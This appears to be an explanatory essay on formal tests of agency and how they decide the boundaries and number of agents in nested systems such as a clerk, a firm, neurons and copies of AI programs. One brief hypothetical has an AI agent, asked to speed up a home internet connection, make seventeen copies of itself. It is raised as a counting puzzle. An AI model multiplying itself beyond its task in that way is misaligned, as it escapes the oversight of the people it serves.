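# How formal tests of agency bound and count agents in nested and overlapping systems

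## What does it mean to bound and count agents in a nested system?

An agent, loosely, is a system that perceives its surroundings, acts on them and pursues goals, and that is part of some larger system. Some philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have tried to replace this loose description with a test of agency, a formal rule for deciding whether, or how far, a system is an agent. Their usual examples are a rock, a thermostat and a robot, each considered on its own. But most of the agents people care about contain other agents, belong to larger ones or share parts with their neighbours, and it is much less clear how to apply a test of agency to them.

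Suppose a clerk at a small firm adds up some invoices on a calculator, finds that a supplier has charged twice, and withholds the second payment. The number of agents involved depends on what one is prepared to count. Most people would count only the clerk. Someone could also fairly credit the clerk and the calculator together with catching the error, since the clerk did not do the sum unaided. The supplier will complain that the firm refused to pay, which treats the firm as the agent. And if every neuron in the clerk's brain counts, because each takes in signals and sends out others, there are tens of billions of agents.

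The clerk, the clerk with the calculator, and the firm are all candidate systems, meaning sets of parts that someone might propose as an agent. A candidate's boundary separates its parts from its environment. Two candidates overlap if they share at least one part, and they are nested if one lies wholly inside the other, as the clerk lies inside the firm. Candidates often overlap without being nested. For example, if the clerk is also treasurer of a chess club, the firm and the club share a part, but neither contains the other.

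### Entities come before agents

Biehl's (2018) doctoral thesis in artificial life, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, gives the most explicit treatment of the assumptions behind a definition of agents. Its working definition of an agent is a distinguished entity, contained within a strictly larger system, that exhibits perception, action and goal-directedness. "Strictly larger" means an agent can never be everything that exists, even for a moment. "Distinguished" means only that perceiving, acting and having goals set the entity apart from other entities.

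Agents are therefore a subset of entities, so identifying the agents requires a set of entities that includes all of them. As Biehl remarks, if we know of a green agent, then a definition on which all entities are blue must be wrong.

In everyday life, we rely on language and habit to pick out things. Biehl works with simple simulated worlds, where we have no such guide. In the game of life, one of his examples, the cells of a grid turn black or white by a fixed rule, and a small pattern called a glider appears to crawl across the grid. The grid contains only cells and their colours, so somebody has to decide that the glider is a thing. Biehl calls this the problem of identity, and he points out that it can be solved trivially by counting every pattern as an entity. Half a glider together with half of an unrelated pattern far away would then be an entity, and so would an animal's leg together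 with part of a nearby tree trunk.

His own proposal is much narrower. A pattern is an entity only if every part of it makes the rest more probable. Put formally, for every way of cutting the pattern into parts, the probability of the whole must exceed the product of the probabilities of the parts:

p(whole) > p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …

An arm makes the rest of a human body far more likely to be there, whereas a monkey's leg makes a tree trunk only slightly more likely. Soap bubbles also meet the condition, since half a bubble lasts only a split second. The condition is only meant to identify candidates for agency, so it can include soap bubbles even though nobody considers them agents. The thesis goes on to define action and perception for entities, but not goal-directedness, so it does not provide a complete test of agency.

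In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) discuss reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. They hold that an observer must first determine which entity is under discussion, and only then ask whether it originates its own actions, has goals and adapts its behaviour to them. In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) start from a quite different place, agents built on language models, but also hold that we must be able to tell an agent from its environment, and from other agents, before we credit it with planning or reasoning.

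### Four test cases

A person using tools is clearly an agent, but it is less clear where that agent ends. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick can be part of the person's means of acting and observing, or it can be another object in the room. They think nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries like this. The choice of boundary matters because it can change quantities such as the best policy available to the agent.

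**Neurons in a brain.** In this case the whole is clearly an agent, and the doubt is about the parts. A neuron receives and sends signals, which looks like a minimal form of perception and action, but it is hard to say what goal it pursues. Some thinkers have argued that a mind consists of smaller agents. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) observe in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that, on this view, there is no privileged level at which to locate agency. Biologists face a milder version of the same difficulty because cells differ in how independently they act. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) contrast blood cells with neurons on this point in *The Information Theory of Individuality*.

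**Employees in a firm** are plainly agents, and the open question is whether the firm is also one, a composite agent with the employees as its members. Biehl lists companies among the more controversial examples of agents. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) traces one view to the philosopher Peter French: a corporation's internal decision structure lets us redescribe what its people do as something the corporation intends, so the corporation is itself an agent, and its agency is more than the sum of its members' agency. Jørgensen and colleagues require less, ascribing agency to a group when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour.

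The law treats a corporation as one actor, even after every part of it has changed. But this is a practical convention, so it is weak evidence about what a formal test should find.

A whole, such as a firm, does not simply inherit the boundaries of its parts. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) sets out conditions under which several interacting agents can be described as one higher-level agent. The channels through which the members influence one another then lie inside the collective. An email from the clerk to the manager crosses two boundaries if the clerk and the manager are treated as separate agents, but it crosses none if the firm is treated as the agent.

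**Copies in parallel.** In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself to do the work. The original and its copies could count as one agent, because they all began identical, or as eighteen, because each has its own task and memory.

Part of the difficulty is that it is unclear what a copy consists of. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists the options that the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished for language models. One could count the model itself, each run of it on particular hardware, each "virtual instance" (a run that need not stay on one machine), or each thread (a series of virtual instances that continue one conversation in turn). One chip can serve many conversations at once, and one conversation can pass between two models, so these ways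 of counting give different totals for the same activity. They also differ on whether the candidates overlap. All eighteen copies share the trained model if it is part of each copy, but they may share nothing if each copy is only a separate stream of working memory.

### Is it an agent, where does it end, and how many are there?

People run these three questions together because for an isolated animal one glance answers all of them. In the clerk's office they come apart.

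Suppose the clerk with the calculator passes a test of agency. The clerk alone might also pass, and so might the whole firm, so one positive result doesn't show where the agent ends. To learn more, someone has to test the other candidates and then decide what to do with the results.

That decision determines the count. If the clerk and the clerk-with-calculator both pass, few people would conclude that two agents sat at the desk. If the clerk and the manager both pass, everyone would count two. Both cases produce two yes verdicts, but the candidates overlap in the first case and are separate in the second, and the verdicts don't show that difference.

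Clear boundaries can still leave open how many agents there are. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, with Anna taking the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty does not care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will never restrain Betty, and the law must treat them as two agents. But if each twin is content so long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's misdeeds, and only punishing both will deter either. Arbel and colleagues argue that, for the purpose of deterrence, the twins are then a single agent. There are two bodies in both versions, but the number of agents depends on the twins' goals. One can resist the conclusion that the twins are a single agent, because a count chosen to make punishment work need not serve any other purpose.

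### Three counting rules

A counting rule turns verdicts or scores on candidate systems into a number of agents. Authors seldom state which rule they use. Three such rules are common enough to name.

- The single-candidate rule: judge only the system one is handed.
- The keep-all rule: examine every candidate and keep each one that passes.
- The keep-best rule: where candidates overlap, keep only the one with the highest score.

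A toy example shows how much they can differ. A world has three parts, a clerk, a calculator and a manager. Each part can be in or out of a candidate system, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, or seven without the empty one. Suppose a test scores each candidate from 0 to 1, with a pass mark of 0.5. The scores below are invented.

| Candidate system | Score | Passes? | Beats every candidate it overlaps? |
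|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 0.8 | yes | no |
| Calculator | 0.1 | no | no |
| Manager | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Clerk + calculator | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Clerk + manager | 0.4 | no | no |
| Calculator + manager | 0.2 | no | no |
| All three | 0.6 | yes | no |

The three rules give different counts from the same seven scores. The single-candidate rule gives one agent if the candidate is the whole firm, but none if it is the calculator. The keep-all rule gives four: the clerk, the manager, the clerk with the calculator, and the firm. The keep-best rule gives two: the clerk with the calculator, which displaces both the clerk and the firm, and the manager, who outscores every other candidate that includes the manager.

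The single-candidate rule suits anyone who already knows which system they care about, such as an engineer with a particular robot. It also fits Abel and colleagues' view that one must choose a boundary before judging agency. Its weakness is that the number of agents it counts depends entirely on which candidates someone submits.

Krakauer and colleagues make the best case for the keep-all rule, although their subject is biological individuality, which is broader than agency. They want a procedure that could find individuals in raw measurements, even on another planet, with minimal prior knowledge of what to expect. So they let individuality come in degrees and occur at any level, and they allow individuals to contain other individuals. Biologists see no need to choose between organelles and the cells that contain them, or between ants and their colonies. But the total can grow very quickly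 under this rule, because any candidate system may count, and ten parts give 1,023 candidates while twenty give more than a million. The total also depends on the pass mark. In the toy example, raising it to 0.65 excludes the firm and leaves three.

The main precedent for the keep-best rule is integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. Biehl notes that its proponents identify a single entity, the "main complex", in each system they study. He adds that they designed their measures for neural networks inside an agent, not for finding agents in a wider world, so applying the rule to agency needs its own defence. Oddly, the rule also means that if the firm's score in the table rose from 0.6 to 0.95 and nothing else changed, the clerk-with-calculator and the manager would both stop counting as agents because they belong to something that scores higher, even though neither had lost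 any ability.

The count also depends on how the rule is worded. Suppose the firm scores 0.75, above the manager and below the clerk-with-calculator. If an agent must score higher than every candidate it overlaps, the manager is ruled out by the firm and the firm by the clerk-with-calculator, so only the clerk-with-calculator counts as an agent. If the rule instead selects the highest scorer, removes every candidate that overlaps it, and repeats with those left, the firm is removed in the first round and the manager is selected later, which makes two agents.

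Biehl leaves open whether entities may overlap, but allowing it causes a problem in his work. He defines what an entity perceives by how different surroundings change the probabilities of its possible futures. This works if only one of those futures can happen. When two entities share the same past and then continue differently within a single history, both futures happen, and the probabilities no longer form a proper distribution. One then has to select a subset of futures that exclude each other, and different selections can give different perceptions. Biehl tried two selections in one of his small examples and got slightly different results. He suggests a possible axiom that bans such pairs, which would restore a unique answer, but the entities that meet his own definition violate it.

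## Can a test of agency find the boundary, or must it be given one?

Every counting rule starts from a list of candidate systems. The best-known tests of agency cannot produce this list. They are applied to a system's behaviour, so somebody must first specify what the system is and which signals pass in and out of it. Given only a recording of the clerk's office, these tests could not identify the clerk, the firm, or both as candidates.

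Most of these tests descend from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which we treat something as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. In the physical stance, we instead predict its behaviour from physical laws and what it is made of. On Dennett's view, we are justified in ascribing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. If we know that the clerk wants to save the firm money and believes the supplier has charged twice, we can predict, without examining the clerk's neurons, that the second payment will not go out.

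Dennett's intentional stance works at more than one level. A supplier can predict what a firm's clerk will do from the clerk's beliefs and what the firm will do from its policies, and both predictions may be good. So two nested systems can both meet Dennett's criterion, but the criterion leaves open whether they count as two agents.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. They call anything that is not an agent a device. A device description states directly which outputs follow which inputs, while an agent description names a goal from which we work out the outputs. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is borderline because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature"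 are about equally simple. The go-playing network in the program AlphaGo counts as an agent because its device description is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is short. This holds even though the network only reacts to the current board.

The observer in this test doesn't know which device or which goal might be at work, so the calculation averages over many of each:

M_d = Σ w_d × P(outputs | inputs, device d)

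M_g = Σ w_u × P(outputs | inputs, goal u)

M_d is the device mixture and M_g the agent mixture. The weights w in each mixture add up to 1, and they record how plausible each device or goal seemed beforehand. For each goal, the model agent takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The calculation averages over values of ε as well, so a clumsy agent can still pass. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

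P(agent) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small maze with four coloured balloons. A device picks its next move using only its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which still allows hundreds of trillions of different devices. An agent has one of four goals, one for each balloon. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of probability, so a lower score means a better prediction.

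| Walk | Cost as device | Cost as agent | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles, 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 0.00 |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | 0.00 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 1.00 |
| To a balloon by a long detour | 83.5 | 72.0 | 1.00 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | 1.00 |
| At random, 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The direct walk to a balloon favours the agent description over the device description by about 940 to 1. The triangle still passed as an agent when it took a detour of 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, because few devices would have ended up at that balloon at all. The test classifies the random walk as a device with fairly high confidence, but only because it must divide all the probability between the two descriptions. Both predicted the walk worse than guessing each of the four directions with equal probability, which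 would have scored 138.6 (lower is better).

The walk with a change of target passes the test only if the observer allows for changes of goal. Otherwise, its score as an agent rises to 92.1 (lower is better), and the device description scores better. The calculation does not distinguish one agent that changes its goal from two agents that take turns steering.

All of this assumes that a boundary has already been drawn. For simplicity, Orseau and colleagues explicitly assume "a clearly identified system" that receives a sequence of inputs and returns a sequence of outputs. In the maze, the triangle is the system and its moves are the outputs because the experimenters set it up that way.

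To get round this, we could run the test on every candidate, but the results would be hard to compare. If the candidate is the clerk, the keys the clerk presses are outputs and the calculator's display is an input. If the candidate is the clerk with the calculator, both are internal, and the only input is the invoice and the only output is the payment decision. If P(agent) were 0.9 for the clerk and 0.99 for the pair, the two figures would be based on different records of behaviour, so the higher one would not show that the pair has the better boundary. We could compare the candidates more fairly by describing everything that happened in the whole office under each division into agents, and finding which division gives the shortest description.

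### Two walkers with one goal

The smallest version of that comparison has two triangles in the maze. Orseau and colleagues tested only one at a time, so the calculation below is a new extension of their test.

Suppose both walkers go straight to the red balloon. If each has its own goal, and all four goals are equally likely, the probability that both have red is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. If they share a single goal, the probability that it is red is 1/4. Once we know the goals, the steps themselves are equally probable on either account, so they cancel out. The shared goal is ahead by a factor of four, which is 2 bits. For n walkers and G equally likely goals, the two probabilities are 1/Gⁿ and 1/G, and the saving is

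(n − 1) log₂ G bits

If ten walkers all head for the same one of four possible goals, describing them with one shared goal instead of ten separate ones saves 18 bits, which is equivalent to odds of about 262,000 to 1 in favor of the shared goal. This saving is the same however long the walks are. If one walker heads for red and another for green, many of one walker's steps count as mistakes under a shared goal, and that penalty grows with the length of the walk.

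It is tempting to conclude that ten walkers with an 18-bit saving are one agent. But ten commuters who run for the same train would produce the same saving, and they may never have met. Devices can produce it too. Two thermostats of the same model share a mechanism, so we can describe the mechanism once and add that there are two of them, which saves a whole description. Nobody would infer that a thermostat in Leeds and another in Lisbon are a single thermostat. (Copies of one program raise the same difficulty.)

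The saving also depends on the list of goals the observer starts with. If that list had 1,024 entries instead of four, the same two walks would save 10 bits instead of 2. Walkers who share a goal in this sense can also be in conflict. If the red balloon holds a single prize, "reach red" describes both walkers, but each would prefer that the other not get there.

One agent can also have different goals for different parts. Someone steering both triangles might send one to red and the other to green. The simpler description would then give the triangles separate goals, even though one person controls both.

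Evidence from interventions would be more useful, and counting the bits in a record of undisturbed walks cannot replace it. If an experimenter blocks one of the commuters, the others will keep running, whereas a teammate might turn back to help or take over the blocked person's job. Tests built on causal graphs use this kind of evidence, and can also check whether two decisions serve the same utility.

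### Scoring any set of decisions

A more recent paper, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), starts from a causal model rather than a single system with one stream of inputs and outputs. A causal model is a diagram of variables in which arrows show what directly affects what. Here, some of the variables are possible decisions. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we predict those decisions by assuming that they serve some goal than by guessing at random.

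To do this we need to know what behaviour a goal predicts, and agents differ in competence. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that someone could achieve at the goal, and for each level they take the most random policy that achieves it. This keeps extra assumptions to a minimum. They then use whichever of these policies best predicts the actual behaviour:

MEG = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(D | what D depends on) − log 1/|D| ) ]

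Here π′ is one of the "most random" policies, the sum runs over the decisions D, |D| is the number of options for each decision, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the average log probability it gives to the mouse's moves is −0.50. A coin toss gets −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. (A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is just as predictable.)

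If nobody knows the goal, the measure can be the highest score across all utility functions over some chosen target variables. MacDermott and colleagues also leave the choice of decisions open. They define the score for any "hypothesised set of decision variables", so the clerk's decisions are one candidate, and the clerk's and the manager's decisions together are another.

The clerk decides whether to pay an invoice that is wrong half the time, and the manager decides whether to renew a contract that is worth renewing half the time. (The office example and its figures are not from the paper.) Both always decide correctly, and each scores 0.69 alone. Scored together, with the firm's money as the target, they reach 1.39, twice as much. But two mice in separate mazes would also score twice as much together if the target were their total cheese. The formula adds up evidence over decisions, so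 a larger set of decisions has a higher ceiling. MacDermott and colleagues also note that a larger decision problem gives more opportunity to see evidence of a goal.

We can also include a pigeon on the windowsill that turns left or right for reasons unrelated to the invoice. If the target is still the invoice, the best-fitting policy treats the pigeon's turns as coin tosses, and they add exactly zero to the score. The clerk and the pigeon together score 0.69, the same as the clerk alone. Under the keep-all rule, the pair would pass whenever the clerk does. With ten unrelated decisions, only one of which serves a goal, 512 different sets contain that decision, and all of them would pass.

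One obvious fix is to divide the score by the number of decisions. This solves the pigeon problem, because the clerk and pigeon together then score 0.35 per decision, below the clerk's 0.69 alone. But the firm also scores 0.69, so the fix gives no reason to prefer the clerk or the firm over the other. MEG can therefore attribute agency to overlapping systems, but it needs a separate rule to count agents. MacDermott and colleagues set out to measure how far given decisions serve a goal, and the lack of a counting rule is not a failure at that task.

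The comparison also depends on how finely we describe the choices. A clerk who either pays or withholds has a ceiling of 0.69. If we describe the clerk as choosing one of 1,000 possible amounts, the ceiling becomes 6.9. MacDermott and colleagues list this sensitivity to the choice of variables among the limitations of MEG. They also warn that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if we use its own actions as the target and allow enough utility functions, because one of those functions will reward exactly what the policy does.

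In one of their experiments, the choice of goal changed the score even though the boundary was fixed. A simulated walker had to reach a goal region in a grid while avoiding a cliff. When the experimenters widened the region from one square to four, the score against the official goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying. When an algorithm searched for the best-fitting goal instead, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The walker always headed for the nearest squares of the region, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted its moves better.

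### Almost anything can have a goal

Some tests check only whether a system can be interpreted as an agent, not how well that interpretation predicts its behaviour. These tests do not help to find boundaries either. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) suppose that a theorist knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist then looks for an imagined environment, and an event in it that counts as success, for which this behaviour would be the best possible. The environment stands for what the system "believes" and the event for what it "wants".

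For any deterministic system, there is an environment in which the system's behaviour is the only optimal behaviour. The proof uses an environment where any departure from that behaviour permanently ruins every chance of success. A stapler that drives in a staple whenever someone presses it can therefore be interpreted as a perfectly rational agent that believes doing anything else would make success impossible. Random systems also have an interpretation, though it may be trivial.

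McGregor and colleagues call this a "no-go theorem" of a sort, and a challenge for any attempt to recognise agents by their behaviour, such as that of Orseau and colleagues. If having some interpretation were enough to pass a test of agency, all seven candidates in a three-part office would pass, and the number of agents would just be the number of ways to choose one or more parts.

Orseau and colleagues can answer that not every goal deserves the same weight. The stapler's strange goal takes as long to write down as the stapler's behaviour, so assuming that goal doesn't shorten the description. In the maze, only four goals were available, and none was to do exactly what the system did. The answer seems right, but it makes the test's result depend on the weights. They acknowledge a related problem with devices. If devices can be any computer program and are penalised only for length, then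 some devices contain a complete planner, and the description of an agent as a device never has to be much longer than that planner. They suggest penalising computing time as well, which weakens the effect.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) sets a more demanding test of consistency. The theorist supplies both a machine with internal states and a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden, then checks whether the internal states behave like beliefs about the hidden part and whether the machine acts optimally on them. This rules out many interpretations that outward behaviour alone would permit. But the test takes the machine's boundary as given.

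Once the boundary is drawn, we still have to determine which side of it is the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a rule that turns a history of signals into actions, and an environment as a rule that turns a history into observations. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. We could therefore treat the clerk as the environment and everything else in the world as the candidate system. Ruling that out requires a further condition, such as that a simple goal predicts the behavior of one side and not the other.

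### Is the boundary arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues argue that no choice of weights or variables will remove this dependence, because agency can only be measured relative to a reference frame. They argue that an observer needs a separate commitment to settle each of the four properties they require of an agent (individuality, being the source of its actions, goals and adaptation), and they call the set of commitments a frame.

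A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and somebody has to decide whether that goal is meaningful. Whether a system adapts also depends on what counts as a change. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs adapts if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts. Whether a system is the source of its action depends on which variables the observer included in the causal model.

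In a program that learns through a neural network, for example, the agent's boundary could enclose every layer of the network and the random-number generator, or only the last few layers.

They call the commitments in a frame arbitrary, but their argument does not establish this for boundaries. Suppose the clerk weighs 70 kilograms, and 70.1 while holding the calculator. We must say whether we included the calculator, but that does not make weight arbitrary, because we have weighed two different things. Likewise, "is the clerk an agent?" and "is the clerk with the calculator an agent?" are different questions, and each could have a definite answer.

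Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection. They concede that individuality might differ in kind from the other properties, because it selects the system under discussion, and that it is natural to say a new boundary gives a new agent. They reply that their argument does not rest on individuality alone, since the other three properties are frame-dependent too. This reply protects their general conclusion but does not show that one boundary is as good as another. Their claim that nearly all agents have "many plausible boundaries" suggests that other boundaries are implausible, as one around the clerk's left hand and a stapler in the next room would be.

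The case for relativity is stronger for goals. An observer can keep the boundary fixed, watch the same thermostat do the same thing, and still reach a different verdict by changing the standard for a meaningful goal. But this shows that the verdict on a candidate depends on the standard, which does not support the idea that the candidates themselves are arbitrary.

Boundaries are arbitrary only if no fact about the world makes one better than another. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle. If that principle worked, some boundaries would be better than others as a matter of fact. It might not pick out just one, though, because the clerk may be the best unit for predicting this afternoon's payments and the firm the best unit for predicting next year's prices. Abel and colleagues also offer no formal definition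 of a frame and no proof. Physics has rules for converting measurements of speed between frames, but there is no comparable rule yet for converting a verdict on the clerk into a verdict on the firm.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that scores such as MEG measure only how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. One of their arguments, which bears directly on boundaries, involves two mice in the same maze, each able to observe the other's choice. If mouse b sees mouse a walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether a is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and a may be reasoning about b in the same way. This creates a loop in the model that the single-agent version of the method cannot handle, and the game-theoretic alternatives require a great deal of computation.

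A clerk and a manager who second-guess each other would cause the same trouble. Treating the firm as one agent would put this loop of second-guessing inside the boundary and might make the calculation easier, but that is a poor reason to conclude that the firm is one agent. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the score describes a relation between a model and a system, but it does not follow that the score is subjective, because anyone who uses the same model of the 80% mouse will get 0.19.

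*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes a milder position, though it also makes agency relative to stated choices. The observer specifies what counts as outside, which large-scale patterns count as objects, how far ahead to look, and what upkeep the objects receive. Upkeep is included because many objects last only while something maintains them, as a firm lasts only while someone fills the vacancies and pays the rent. The paper denies that this relativity is "an arbitrary observer effect", because the choices are part of specifying the level of description, and it compares systems only under matching choices. On this view boundaries must be stated, and the examples of Abel and colleagues support no stronger claim than that.

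The opposite view is that a real agent should not need anyone else to draw its boundary. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues that if an external agent must define the difference between a system and its surroundings, an infinite regress follows, because that agent would need another agent to define its own boundary. This is a serious problem for the view that observers make things into agents by drawing boundaries around them, but much less of one if the observer only specifies which system a question is about, since the clerk could already have had a boundary. The paper suggests that a system which determined its own boundary would escape the regress, but the mechanism it formalises is for initiating actions, so it gives no procedure for finding the clerk's boundary.

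## How does causal discovery decide which decisions belong to one agent?

Watching ten commuters run for the same train will not show whether they are a team, but blocking one of them and watching the others might. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a test of agency on experiments of this kind. Someone still has to choose the variables, such as whether the clerk pays an invoice and how much money the firm has left. The experiments are then supposed to determine which variables are decisions, what those decisions are for, and which of them belong to the same agent, so nobody has to specify these in advance.

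Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the ideal size for blocking a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues think the agents-and-devices test could mistake this rock for an agent, because that test considers only what a system actually does.

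### The mouse on the ice

Their smallest example is another mouse, in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D). This choice affects the square it reaches (X), which affects whether it gets cheese (U). The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9.

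An ordinary causal graph of the mouse example has three variables and two arrows, D → X → U. For each variable, Kenton and colleagues add a second variable for its mechanism, the rule by which it depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism of U is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. The graph can also have arrows between mechanisms, and Kenton and colleagues call it a mechanised causal graph.

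The extra arrows are needed because the mouse's best choice depends on both the ice and the cheese. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If it chooses left, the probability is 1 minus that value.

| p (reaches chosen square) | q (cheese on the right) | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
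| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

To find out whether the mouse adapts, the experimenter has to change the ice or the cheese in every trial, let the mouse learn from earlier trials, and record the decision rule it settles on. Moving the mouse to a different square once changes X in only a single trial, so the mouse has no chance to take the change into account. If the rule changes when only the ice has changed, the experimenter draws an arrow from the mechanism of X to the mechanism of D. If the mouse learns well, the experimenter will draw this arrow and another from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D.

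At this stage the graph doesn't separate what the mouse wants from what it merely has to deal with. It adapts to the ice only because the ice affects its chance of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues separate the two by cutting connections. They call an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V a terminal edge if it passes two checks:

1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter stops W from affecting anything else.
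2. V's mechanism stops responding once the experimenter stops V from affecting anything else.

Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to care about the ice, so the arrow from the ice fails check 1. The arrow from the cheese passes because U has no further effects to cut. It also passes check 2, because if the mouse's choice didn't affect where it landed, the mouse would have no reason to change its decision rule when the cheese moved. A creature that turned mechanically towards the smell of cheese would fail check 2, because it would keep turning even when this made no difference. The only terminal edge therefore runs from the cheese to the decision rule, which shows that the mouse wants cheese rather than a particular square.

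### From terminal edges to a number of agents

The paper's Algorithm 2 turns terminal edges into agents. It labels a variable as a decision node if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and as a utility node if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. It then gives the same colour to all the decision and utility nodes that terminal edges link together, whichever way the edges point and however many steps the link takes. Each colour is one agent. The number of agents is therefore the number of connected components in the graph of terminal edges, leaving out variables that have no such edges. (A connected component is a group of variables with links among themselves and none to anything outside.)

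The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, so it has one component and one agent. A chain X → Y → Z in which no mechanism responds to another has no terminal edges, so it has no agents. Every component has at least one decision and one utility, so the number of agents can't exceed the number of either. A graph of a company with 1,000 employees contains at most one agent if its only utility node is the company's profit.

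Causal discovery counts the ten commuters as ten agents if the graph has a separate utility node for each person catching the train. This improves on comparing description lengths, because a single goal shared by all ten would have had a shorter description.

So this test determines part of the boundary. The experimenter supplies the variables, and the test uses the terminal edges to group the decisions into agents. But the boundary encloses only decisions, so we can't use it to determine whether the mouse's whiskers or the clerk's calculator are part of the agent.

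Each decision node gets exactly one colour. Kenton and colleagues do not discuss what this means for nested systems, but it follows that a clerk and the firm cannot both appear as agents in the same graph. If the clerk's decisions and the manager's both serve the firm's profit, they all share a colour and the only agent is the firm. If the clerk works for one bonus and the manager for another, there are two agents and the firm isn't one of them. The keep-all and keep-best rules start from overlapping candidates, whereas Algorithm 2 divides the decisions into groups that cannot overlap.

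Kenton and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true graph under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can replace any mechanism with any other. The most important assumption for counting agents is that each connected group of decisions and utilities in the true graph is exactly one agent. The theorem therefore shows that the experiments will find these groups, but not that each group is an agent.

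The premise is not always true. Suppose the clerk pays the firm's invoices and, as treasurer of the chess club, also collects its subscriptions. If neither job affects the other's money, the two decisions fall into separate components, and the clerk counts as two agents. Kenton and colleagues argue that no experiment on the graph could show whether the same agent makes two unrelated decisions like these, so they assume for simplicity that only separate agents reason about their decisions independently. Outside the graph, one could easily check for a shared agent by sending the clerk home and seeing whether both jobs stop. The result would not affect the colouring rule's count, because the rule uses only terminal edges.

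The method can also miss an agent. In one of the paper's examples, agent A's choice affects only agent B's utility, while A's own utility depends on what B does. A could still gain by adopting a rule that B will take into account, as with a credible threat. But A's choice has no direct path to A's utility, so Algorithm 2 finds no terminal edge into that choice and reports only B.

### An actor and a critic

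A clerk and a firm could still both be agents in two different graphs of the same office. Kenton and colleagues show how with an actor-critic program, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each available action would bring (Q), and the actor reads the predictions and picks an action (A). The action affects the state of the world (S), which determines the reward (R). The actor's utility, Y, is simply the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is

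W = −(R − Y)²

which is highest when the prediction matches the reward. Neither part has the reward itself as its utility.

Suppose action 1 brings a reward 80% of the time and action 2 brings one 30% of the time. (These figures are not from the paper.) The critic predicts 0.8 and 0.3, and the actor picks action 1. The experimenter then swaps the effects of the two actions but freezes the critic's predictions. The actor keeps picking action 1, because the critic still predicts more reward for it, so there is no arrow from the mechanism of S to the actor's decision rule. If the experimenter unfreezes the critic, its predictions change to 0.3 and 0.8 and the actor switches to action 2, which shows that the actor adapts to the world only through the critic.

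One terminal edge runs from the mechanism of Y to the actor's rule, and another runs from the mechanism of W to the critic's rule. No terminal edge connects these two pairs, so the program consists of two agents.

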